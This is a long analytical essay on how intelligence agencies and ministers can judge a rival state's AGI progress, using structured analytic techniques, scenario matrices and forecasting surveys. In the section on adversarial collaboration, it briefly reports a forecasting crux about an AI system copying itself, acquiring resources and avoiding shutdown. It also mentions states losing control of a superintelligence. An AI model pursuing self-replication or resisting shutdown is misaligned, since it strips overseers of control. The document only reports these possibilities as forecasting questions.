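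Both men were intelligence officers defending their profession's right to overrule outside scientists, so they had little reason to collect cases in which the scientists were right. Lubbock, an outside fuel expert, showed that a rocket like the one at Peenemünde was possible. Britain's cordite specialists probably understood cordite rockets very well, but the Peenemünde rocket was not the kind they described.

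An American analyst who expects AGI to come from ever larger language models will watch for enormous Chinese data centres. If she is right about the method, her technical knowledge will help her judge China's progress. If another method works, she may see no giant data centre and conclude that China is doing nothing important, or see one and warn of a threat that will never appear. She should therefore state the method she has assumed beside her date for AGI, and say what she would expect to see if China were using another.

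### Why these cases give no odds

An analyst cannot learn from the three cases how often experts wrongly dismiss a rival's technology. Historians write about the V-2 because a famous adviser was wrong and rockets then fell on London. They rarely write about the many times an adviser dismissed a far-fetched weapon that never appeared.

Suppose that experts dismissed 100 rival projects and were wrong about five of them. If historians wrote about four of the five mistakes but only two of the 95 correct dismissals, readers would see experts wrong in four cases out of six, when the true rate was one in 20. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

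False alarms can go unnoticed in the same way. In the early 1960s Clark read a series of annual Air Force estimates that the Soviet Union was probably developing a certain kind of radar for its fighters. As far as he could tell more than a decade later, it never had. No crisis followed, and without his article few people outside the Air Force would know of the mistake. Keegan's false alarm is better known because he took it to the press.

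Calculating a real base rate would require a full list of past estimates, chosen before anyone checked how they had turned out. A researcher could, for example, compare every declassified American estimate of a new Soviet weapon from 1950 to 1980 with what the Soviet Union built. The results would still be more informative about missiles and radars than about AGI, because in most of those cases somebody already knew that the weapon could work.

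## Structured techniques for exposing assumptions about AGI

Nobody knows reliably how often past estimates of rivals' technology were wrong, so analysts have to examine the assumptions behind each estimate. Intelligence agencies have set procedures for doing this, called structured analytic techniques. Suppose a minister receives the judgment that "Country B's new model shows it could gain a decisive advantage within three years." That one sentence combines a fact about a model with several guesses about AGI, rival companies and Country B's government.

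### Evidence, assumptions and judgments

American intelligence agencies have a written rule against mixing these up. According to a research note from NIU, the agencies' university, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to require regular checks on how well agencies express uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 implemented that requirement in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015 and has since amended it, partly to require annual training for analysts in the standards.

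The directive defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions that analysts draw from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should distinguish both from the underlying information. They should state an assumption openly if it is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the evidence, explain what would happen to the judgment if the assumption were wrong, and name indicators that would change the judgment. The belief that somebody can build AGI within three years is the linchpin of the judgment about Country B, and it covers a question that no evidence can yet settle.

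The judgment's worst fault is the word "shows", which presents a forecast as an observation. "Could" is nearly as bad because it fits any probability above zero. The directive requires analysts to choose from fixed sets of terms, in which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent and "almost no chance" means 1 to 5. A better version might read: "Country B's new model performs about as well as the best American models of six months ago. We judge that Country B is very unlikely to gain a decisive advantage within three years. This judgment assumes that AGI is reachable in that time. If it isn't, Country B has almost no chance of gaining such an advantage."

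Even the better version could mislead a minister who acts once the probability reaches 10 per cent. In the worked example, the rival's release raised the believer's estimate from 9.2 to 18.4 per cent, which was enough to change her advice, but both figures count as "very unlikely". A minister whose threshold falls inside a band needs the analyst's number as well as the term.

Analysts can also state how confident they are in a judgment, but not in the same sentence as its likelihood, because readers confuse the two. An analyst might think a decisive advantage very unlikely but have little confidence in that judgment, because so little evidence bears on AGI. Even so, the directive warns analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

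In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman question whether reviewers can apply these standards consistently, and whether reasoning that meets them produces more accurate judgments. In a related 2019 study, *Better Together*, Marcoci and other colleagues had 15 people use the standards to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly, even after training. Averaging several ratings was much more reliable, and the study recommended at least three raters for each report.

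### What the 2026 threat assessment assumes

Each year the American agencies publish one estimate that anyone can check against the directive's standards. In the foreword to the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), ODNI expects AI and quantum computing to have "a significant impact on national security". Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, an article for the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, notes that this is the first edition with a section devoted to technology, and that it covers China's goal of displacing American leadership in AI by 2030. The part on AI is about a page long.

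A US intelligence assessment calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", notes its use in combat and identifies China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, repeated the judgment about China to senators on 18 March. She also said that AI would probably accelerate threats in cyberspace, according to IANS's *Global rivalry, AI, and missiles reshape threat landscape*.

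The foreword doesn't mention AGI, and neither does Gabbard's testimony as IANS reported it. The omission is easy to defend for most of what she told the senators, because the assessment focuses on threats "primarily during the next year", and few people expect a rival to build AGI and dominate the world with it in that time. China can be the most capable competitor today whether AGI arrives in 2028 or never, and AI already helps hackers.

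The phrase about the 21st century, however, covers another 74 years. The believer could take it to mean that whoever leads in AI will run the world, while the doubter could take it to mean that AI will matter in the way electricity did. Both could sign the sentence without noticing that they disagreed. That ambiguity may help a document that has to represent all the agencies, but it doesn't help a minister decide what a delay to Chinese AI is worth. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission did better in 2025, when it stated its presumption about Chinese quantum computing outright. The agencies may have done the same for AGI in a classified estimate.

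### Checking the key assumptions

The standard handbook is the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. According to the RAND review *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), the primer covers diagnostic techniques that make assumptions and arguments visible, contrarian techniques that challenge the current view, and imaginative techniques that look for new possibilities. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a companion volume for its own courses, also titled *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008).

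The key assumptions check is the simplest of the diagnostic techniques. Analysts write down their current judgment where everyone can see it, then list every premise it depends on, including unstated ones. They ask why each premise must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions. Finally, they remove the premises the judgment does not need and consider what information would undermine the rest.

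The primer's example is the 2002 hunt for the Washington sniper. Investigators assumed they were looking for a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The killers were a man and a teenage boy, both black, in a blue car. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, wrote the foreword to *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by the CIA veteran Heuer. He asks there how often a failed forecast depended on a premise that nobody had tested, even though the agency already had information that should have cast doubt on it.

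The check might look like this for Country B. The confidence levels are invented and reflect an analyst whose views fall somewhere between the two advisers'.

| Assumption | Confidence | What would refute it | Effect on the judgment if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can build AGI within three years | Low | Nothing conclusive until the three years are over, though two generations of models with no gains on long, unsupervised work would count against it | Almost no chance remains, unless specialised AI is enough |
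| The model's scores reflect general ability | Medium | Much lower scores on new kinds of problem written after its release | The model is poor evidence of how far Country B has got |
| Country B can overtake the leaders as well as follow them | Low | Progress that stalls when other countries' companies stop it copying their models | Country B stays close but never leads, unless it steals a model |
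| Country B can get enough computing power | Medium | Counts of chips and electricity use far below what the leaders need | Any breakthrough probably comes after the three years |
| Its government would use the lead against other states | Medium | Years in which it leaves its AI companies to pursue profit | The gain is mostly commercial |
| The lead would last long enough to use | Low | Rivals that reproduce each breakthrough within months | The judgment fails even if AGI arrives on time |

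The new model is evidence about Country B's engineers, and perhaps about whether the country can keep up, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a lead would last or what the government would do with one. The agency obscured this in its original sentence by treating one impressive release as evidence for all six assumptions.

The believer and the doubter could probably agree on this list in an afternoon. Their confidence ratings would differ mostly in the row about AGI, where the believer would write "high" and the doubter "very low". The check can't settle who is right, but it would show the minister that her advisers disagree mainly about AGI, not about Country B's engineers.

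Analysts may never think to list an assumption they all share. The British army's 1943 paper on the German rocket didn't list its assumption about cordite, apparently because it wasn't recognized as one. An office in which everyone expects AGI by 2028 could produce a careful table of assumptions about chips and spies with no row for when AGI will arrive, so it should invite an outsider who disagrees.

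The refutation column is also weaker than it looks, because no evidence found next year could refute the claim that AGI is reachable within three years, though it could refute most of the other assumptions. For the AGI claim, the analyst can at best name evidence that would lower her confidence and say by how much.

### Competing hypotheses

Heuer devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. Analysts first list every plausible hypothesis, preferably with help from people who see the problem differently. They put the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. They favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, however much evidence supports the others.

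A small matrix for Country B compares two accounts of what its government and leading company are doing:

| Evidence | Racing to AGI | Commercial competition |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores close to the best in the world | Consistent | Consistent |
| The company's founder says that AGI is the goal | Consistent | Consistent |
| The company buys every advanced chip it can get | Consistent | Consistent |
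| It pays very high salaries to leading researchers | Consistent | Consistent |
| The head of government meets the founder | Consistent | Consistent |
| Anyone can download the model free of charge | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The government holds back better foreign chips to protect its own chipmakers | Inconsistent | Consistent |

Five of the seven rows have the same mark in both columns, so they don't help to choose between the hypotheses. They include the strong model and the founder's talk of AGI, which are probably the items that would make the news. An analyst who began with the idea of a race could feel confident because five of the seven pieces of evidence fit, but one who began with commercial competition could find that all seven fit.

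The matrix favours commercial competition only because of the last two rows, so the analyst has to ask how reliable they are. The company may be giving away its second-best model and keeping the best. The foreign chips may be in use at data centres abroad. If both explanations are true, the matrix no longer provides evidence against a race, but no evidence for one has been added.

The analyst also has to ask what evidence is missing. A government that was racing would probably concentrate its chips at a few sites, tighten security and stop its researchers from publishing. Not seeing these things counts against a race only if the agency would have had a good chance of seeing them.

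Adding a hypothesis can change the result, as it did in the invented example about Keegan's beam weapon. Country B's government might be waiting to copy whoever reaches AGI first, while building the industry it would need to use the copy. All seven items fit this hypothesis as well as they fit commercial competition. It would worry a minister much more, because a country waiting to copy might want good spies more than chips.

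The marks are crude because they don't show how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than another. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the founder would talk about AGI if he were racing and a 45 per cent chance if he just wanted investors. Both cells would be marked "consistent", although the statement is twice as likely in a race, a likelihood ratio of 2. Artner and colleagues cite a critic who thinks that ACH forces analysts to make a great many judgments based on assumptions they never state, and the matrix above needed 14 judgments.

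This matrix is also about intentions, while the agency's judgment was about an outcome. Country B could race to AGI and fail, or a company that only wanted customers could reach it by accident. A matrix that compared "AGI is reachable within three years" with "it is not" would address that judgment more directly, but people who disagree about what test scores measure would fill it in differently.

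### Working from an unlikely outcome

An adviser who thinks AGI is very unlikely may see no point in discussing it. "What if" analysis avoids this problem by assuming that AGI has already arrived. The analyst chooses a possible trigger, works backwards to explain how AGI came about, looks for more than one route, and lists the early signs of each.

An analyst studying Country B might start by assuming that it already has the decisive advantage in 2029, then work backwards through the ways it could have got there. In one, its spies stole a foreign system that was improving itself, and it had enough chips to run the copy. The early signs would be break-ins at foreign laboratories, then a jump in ability that Country B's own research didn't explain. In another, a small team at home found a method that needed far less computing power. The signs would be a group of researchers who suddenly stopped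 publishing and results that no longer depended on the supply of chips. An agency that watched only for giant data centres could miss both.

The believer in near-term AGI should try the same exercise in reverse. She imagines that it is 2029, AGI has not arrived, and Country B's companies supply most of the world's robots and hospital software. She has to explain how the measures she recommended contributed to this, and she may find that chip controls or a crash programme had drawbacks she had ignored.

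High-impact/low-probability analysis suits an office that thinks a decisive advantage is very unlikely but would regret failing to anticipate one. Analysts define the outcome precisely, describe how it could come about, choose indicators for each path, and then look for ways to prevent the outcome or reduce its harm. The last step is the most useful for AGI because even people who think the outcome is unlikely can support cheap precautions.

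Vivid stories can make unlikely events seem more likely than they are. Artner and colleagues mention two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which thinking through scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will happen. That is a fair defence if ministers read them that way. An analyst can help by stating her probability estimate before writing the scenario and explaining any change afterwards.

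### Indicators agreed in advance

Indicators are things that analysts have decided beforehand to watch for and that they review at set times. The primer recommends separate lists for each hypothesis or scenario. For Country B, the two advisers might agree on these thresholds:

| What analysts would see | What it should change |
|---|---|
| The government moves more than half of the country's advanced chips to one or two sites | Raises the chance that it is racing to AGI |
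| The leading laboratory releases nothing for a year while its electricity use keeps rising | Raises the chance that it is hiding its best work |
| A Country B model comes first on a test of unfamiliar problems, months before anyone else matches it | Raises the chance that it can lead as well as follow |
| Outside evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace of research at two laboratories | Raises the chance that AGI is reachable |
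| Competitors match the best new model within four months, three times in a row | Lowers the chance that a lead would last |

The thresholds are invented, but each row needs a number because an indicator like "more investment in AI" would be met every year and further alarm anyone already alarmed. The list should also include events that would lower the estimate. Leopold Aschenbrenner could reconcile both weak and strong Chinese models with his estimate. If he had written an indicator for each beforehand, he would have had to decide which was reassuring.

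Advisers who agree on an event may still disagree about what it means, so they should also write down roughly how far each indicator would change their estimate. If the believer says that a doubling in the pace of research would take her from 60 to 80 per cent, and the doubter says it would take him from 5 to 6, they learn that the indicator won't bring their estimates closer before either has a reputation to defend. The list of indicators also needs revising, because Country B might learn which signs the agency is watching, and a test that is unfamiliar this year may be routine by next year.

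### Team B

Some contrarian techniques have people argue opposing views. In devil's advocacy, one analyst builds the best case against a view that everyone else holds. For two strongly held views, the primer recommends "Team A/Team B", in which separate teams each make the best case for one view and then debate, ideally in front of colleagues who haven't taken sides. This seems well suited to disagreements between people who believe AGI is near and people who doubt it, although the best-known exercise of this kind went wrong.

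In the mid-1970s critics such as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused American intelligence of underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. The president's board of outside advisers wanted other experts to examine the same secret evidence. George H. W. Bush, the director of the CIA, agreed in 1976, though his predecessor had resisted. Three outside teams studied Soviet missile accuracy, air defences and strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the group on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

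Team B's own report explained that the organisers had picked members who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Team B made some good criticisms, including that the agencies counted weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, an error known as mirror-imaging. But it replaced that assumption with another, that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to win such a war, and interpreted the evidence to fit.

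The team's treatment of submarines is the clearest example. It found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a system for detecting submarines without using sound. It called this hard to understand, given Soviet efforts to develop one, and suggested that one might already be in operation without the Americans knowing. The team also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. In *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official, gives the real number as 235.

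The agencies made mistakes in the same direction. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that their estimates from 1974 to 1986 had repeatedly exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range forces. Team B may have made this worse, since the official estimate for 1976 was gloomier than earlier ones, but it can't have caused errors that began before it met.

The exercise failed mainly because of whom the organisers picked. People chosen for thinking the threat was grave concluded that it was grave, so the result was not independent evidence about the Soviet Union. A minister who thought her agency complacent about AGI could repeat the mistake by asking ten people who expect AGI by 2028 to review the files, or make the opposite mistake by asking ten AGI sceptics. Even a panel recruited only for its expertise in AI policy might lean towards short timelines, as the Institute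 for Security and Technology's sample probably did.

Assigning the positions by lot, so that nobody argues from conviction, seems to work less well than real disagreement. Artner and colleagues report academic studies in which devil's advocates did not always get people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already held. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than one playing devil's advocate.

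For AGI, that suggests two teams of equal size whose members believe the positions they argue. Both should have the same evidence and the same duty to state their assumptions. Someone without a strong view should preside and choose the members before anyone knows what the teams will conclude. Each team should also have to say which observation would change its mind, a requirement that Team B's reasoning about submarines could hardly have met.

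### Do the techniques work?

The usual argument for structured techniques is that each one targets a known failing of human thought. Heuer and Pherson call this face validity. It is a reason to try the techniques, but it can't show that they work, and agencies adopted them on a large scale without finding out whether they did. Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 and found that no agency was routinely measuring how the techniques affected its work. Many analysts complained that the techniques took too long.

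Artner and colleagues also examined a small sample of reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. Only a minority used the techniques, and those generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications than the rest. The reports did not always make the reasoning behind the techniques clear. The comparison doesn't show that the techniques caused the wider range, because analysts may use them mostly on questions that already have many plausible answers. It also doesn't measure accuracy. Still, a wider range of outcomes would help a minister whose agency had considered only one future for AI.

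Artner and colleagues found mixed results in the older experiments. In a 2000 study published by the Joint Military Intelligence College, structured testing of hypotheses made analysts much more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in the other. In 2004 the research organisation Mitre found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only in people without a professional background in intelligence.

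Later experiments were less encouraging. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without ACH on a problem with a known statistical answer. The ACH group had been trained in the method but didn't follow all the steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

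In another experiment, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked analysts to judge which of four invented tribes a person belonged to. Those who used ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but those who used no particular method gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Accuracy improved much more when the researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged the answers of several people. Together these steps cut the average error by 61 per cent.

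Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that Britain's Cabinet Office taught analysts in 2016 and 2017. It made no difference to the proportion of participants who showed confirmation bias, or to the proportion who were swayed by the order in which evidence arrived.

*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) offers two explanations of why the techniques might disappoint. The first is that designers treat biases as if they ran in a single direction. A method that cures overconfidence can leave people underconfident, and nobody checks for this. For AGI, a technique that taught analysts to distrust alarming claims would look successful until it led them to miss a warning. The second is that splitting a judgment into many small ones may add random error, because each of those 14 cells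 is another chance for two analysts to differ. The paper does not test these explanations experimentally, but the results for ACH fit them fairly well.

The experiments are limited because their designers knew the answers. Identifying someone's tribe from a list of percentages is very different from judging whether AGI is reachable, where the analyst must first decide what counts as evidence. Most of the experiments tested ACH. The key assumptions check, "what if" analysis and agreed indicators have had much less testing, and it is not known whether they improve judgments about AGI. The key assumptions check at least takes little effort, and a reader can see from the table whether the analyst has included AGI.

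Agencies could test these techniques without waiting for AGI. Artner and colleagues recommend controlled experiments under conditions like those of real intelligence work. An agency could randomly assign analysts to work with or without a given technique, then ask them all to forecast developments in Country B over the next year, such as how its next model will score or how many advanced chips it will install. A year later, it could compare the two groups' errors.

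## Conditional estimates, scenario matrices and elicited forecasts

A key assumptions check can show a minister that her advisers disagree about AGI, but she can't use it to work out how that disagreement affects her decision. To go further, analysts can test a policy against every combination of answers to the disputed questions, ask forecasters for probabilities, or have people who disagree look for evidence that would change someone's mind.

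### Eight worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Foreign Affairs that January. They argue that confident AI policies rest on hidden assumptions, which they turn into three questions:

- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or level off for a long time?
- Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy?
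- Is China racing to build the best models, or concentrating on using AI and planning to imitate others' breakthroughs later?

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight possible worlds. One question is whether AI will become a superintelligence that can improve itself, or will reach a limit while it still excels at some things, such as mathematics, and does badly at others, such as judgment.

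In World One, superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. Sullivan and Feldman say that Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. It would have to choose between a single laboratory, which is easier to guard, and several competing ones, which might succeed sooner. It would also have to work with companies that spend far more on AI than it does. According to Segal, the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Both countries would have reason to agree to restraint, because both could lose control of a superintelligence, but either could gain by cheating. If the United States built superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop everybody else from building it.

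In World Eight, progress levels off, copying is easy and China is not racing. AI resembles 5G mobile networks, where the contest was over who supplied the equipment. Investors hesitate to pay for enormous models that competitors will soon reproduce, and the security argument for public spending weakens. A Manhattan Project would pay for breakthroughs that everyone else could copy. Washington's main task is to get other countries to adopt trusted American and allied systems before cheap Chinese ones.

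Chip export controls are a good test of the matrix because their value changes so much from one world to another.

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Case for chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Very strong: tighten them as far as officials can enforce |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Strong, though harsh controls might persuade Beijing to race |
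| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Almost none if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they buy some time |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Modest: they might lengthen a brief American lead |
| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Good, as long as they don't hinder American sales elsewhere |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Modest: the United States is already comfortably ahead |
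| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Weak, and in extreme cases harmful |
| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Very weak, except for military uses |

Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls only in the four worlds where China races, so the table's other four entries extend their reasoning. The table suggests that the ease of copying matters about as much as superintelligence does. Someone who doubts superintelligence but thinks copying is hard can support the controls, while someone who expects superintelligence but thinks copying is easy has much less reason to. If distillation accounts for half of Chinese companies' progress in catching up, as the Institute for Progress calculates, stopping it may do as much for the American lead as withholding chips.

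The matrix is more useful if an adviser gives each world a probability. Suppose the believer and the doubter both see a 50 per cent chance that copying is hard and a 25 per cent chance that China is racing. The believer gives superintelligence the same 0.6 that she gave AGI, which is generous because superintelligence is harder to build, and the doubter gives it 0.05. If the three answers are independent, the believer puts World One at 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 7.5 per cent, and World Eight at 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 15 per cent. The doubter puts them at about 0.6 and 36 per cent, but even the believer thinks World Eight is twice as likely as World One.

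The answers partly depend on each other. Sullivan and Feldman point out that Beijing's decision to race will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing, and that American export controls can make copying harder. They leave out one step in the formula, which is whether a country with superintelligence could turn it into power over a nuclear-armed rival. An adviser who agrees with Fearon about this would be less worried about World One than they are.

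They want policymakers to choose the world they think most likely, test each proposal against it, and hedge against the most dangerous worlds. Officials would check whether each proposal works in several worlds, whether they could reverse it, and how much damage it would do if they had guessed wrong. The intelligence agencies would watch for changes in the answers to the three questions and update the odds of each world.

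### Definitions before dates

Governments could ask forecasters for those odds, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, in April and May 2026. It asked whether most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent. Assuming it happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

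American security practitioners surveyed at about the same time gave a median date of 2032 for AGI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the median respondent was 90 per cent confident that it would arrive by 2040. The expert panel's figures imply only about a 20 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.25) by 2039. Multiplying medians gives a rough estimate, but a more careful calculation would not close the gap.

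The definitions probably account for part of the gap between the two groups. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The practitioners' definition is human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, with no limit on cost and no requirement that the system be on sale. The two groups also differ in background, and separating the two effects would take a survey that put both definitions to the same people.

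Neither definition suits a threat estimate well. The Forecasting Research Institute's wording would exclude a system that the Chinese army kept secret. It would also exclude one that cost 50 times as much as human analysts, though an intelligence service might pay that much to break a rival's codes. An agency should therefore define AGI to include secret and expensive systems before it asks anyone when AGI will arrive.

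Forecasts can be checked against results. The institute also asked how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of 2026, measured at an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the increase that the median expert predicted by the end of the year had already happened. This should make a minister suspect that the experts' date for AGI is also too late, though progress on software tasks is weak evidence about the professions that will be slowest to automate.

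Forecasters can also answer conditional questions. In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much progress would speed up if each of several hypothetical AI results came true. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* reports on a workshop held by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) on whether the US government would lead a project to build the first AI at a level IAPS labels AIR-10. Participants gave an average probability of 34 per cent, assuming the United States reached that level first, by 2035, with an average 90 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 61 per cent. Policy specialists averaged 40 per cent and professional forecasters 28.

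### Opponents looking for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change the conclusion of at least one side in a disagreement. In adversarial collaboration, the sides work together to find cruxes and then agree on how to test them.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 on the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the 11 "concerned" participants, all AI specialists, and the 11 "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median time spent was 80 hours for the skeptics and 31 for the concerned.

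The median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent among concerned participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among skeptics. The discussion contributed little to the fall among the concerned, since half of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

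The skeptics and the concerned also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The skeptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned 88 per cent, that AI would surpass humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed far more about what would follow. The concerned gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, while the skeptics gave 2450.

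The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5 per cent.

Good cruxes are rare because two people who give an event the same odds should expect, on average, to be as far apart after learning whether it happened as they are now, provided neither would overtake the other. In an invented example, a believer puts the chance that AGI is reachable at 60 per cent and a doubter puts it at 5. Both see a 30 per cent chance that a certain laboratory result will appear by 2028. If it appears, the believer will move to 80 per cent and the doubter to 10. To be consistent, they must fall to about 51 and 3 per cent if it doesn't. Their gap of 55 points would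 therefore grow to 70 with the result or shrink to about 49 without it, and the average of those gaps, weighted by their probabilities, is still 55.

Suppose instead that the believer gives the result a 70 per cent chance and the doubter gives it 10. She would move to 75 per cent if it appeared and 25 if it didn't, while he would move to 30 or about 2. The gap would shrink to 45 points if the result appeared and to about 23 if it didn't. Advisers looking for a crux should therefore choose a question that will be settled soon and whose outcome they disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a related point in its summary, that if one question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

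The 2023 experiment had only 22 participants, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped choose the concerned ones. It was also about human extinction, not a rival's advantage. But its result was not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, about 34 per cent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent that they had not, and 41 per cent that it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory held.

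The clearest attempt to do this for AGI is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", and three of the people behind "AI 2027". Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft. They explain that the idea came from a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of them had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

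Both sides defined strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that its arrival within a decade would not be normal at all. They thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, though the "AI 2027" side's medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They also thought it possible that AI would beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail in 2029 to book a flight to Paris reliably. Both sides had therefore allowed for record scores like those of 2026, which should not have changed either side's mind much.

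A year later, the two sides may disagree about the near term, which they did not before. Kokotajlo and Lifland's team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles outside the laboratory would keep self-improving AI from leading to superintelligence, but they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself. If Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt that AI will start improving itself soon, 2027 will test the dispute much better than 2025 did.

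### A model paragraph

An agency that can't settle the dispute can still write an estimate that readers on both sides can use. The figures here come from the believer's estimate after the rival's release in the earlier worked example.

> We judge that there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody can build AGI by the end of 2031. By AGI we mean a system that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual tasks, even if its owner keeps it secret or it costs too much for ordinary business. If AGI is reachable by then, we see a 30 per cent chance that Country B will gain a decisive advantage over us in that time, and if it is not, a 1 per cent chance. The combined estimate is about 18 per cent. We have low confidence in the first figure, and some of our analysts put it at 5 per cent, which would make the combined estimate about 2.5 per cent. Each 10-point change in the first figure changes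 the combined estimate by about 3 points.

The combined estimate is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.184. A minister who puts the chance of AGI at 30 per cent can apply the agency's conditional estimates and get a little under 10 per cent. She can use the agency's judgment of Country B, which is the part it is best placed to make, without accepting its view of AGI. If she also disagrees with its conditional estimate of 30 per cent, she knows which number to dispute.

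### What could go wrong with the numbers

Some analysts would call 18 per cent false precision, since nobody has a record of forecasting decisive advantages. Suppose the agency thinks its prior could reasonably lie between 40 and 70 per cent, and the chance of a decisive advantage with AGI between 15 and 45. The combined estimate could be from about 7 to 32 per cent. The minister should see that range, rather than a vaguer word such as "could", because her threshold of 10 per cent falls inside it.

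Readers also drop the conditions attached to estimates. They could easily take the IAPS figure of 34 per cent to mean a one-in-three chance that the government will build such a system, but the figure is conditional on the United States getting there first, by 2035. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance of that should cut it to 17 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 estimate has a condition too, which people drop when they say that experts expect AGI in 2050. Agencies can reduce the problem by putting the condition and the number in the same sentence, and by giving the combined figure so that nobody has to use a conditional one as the headline.

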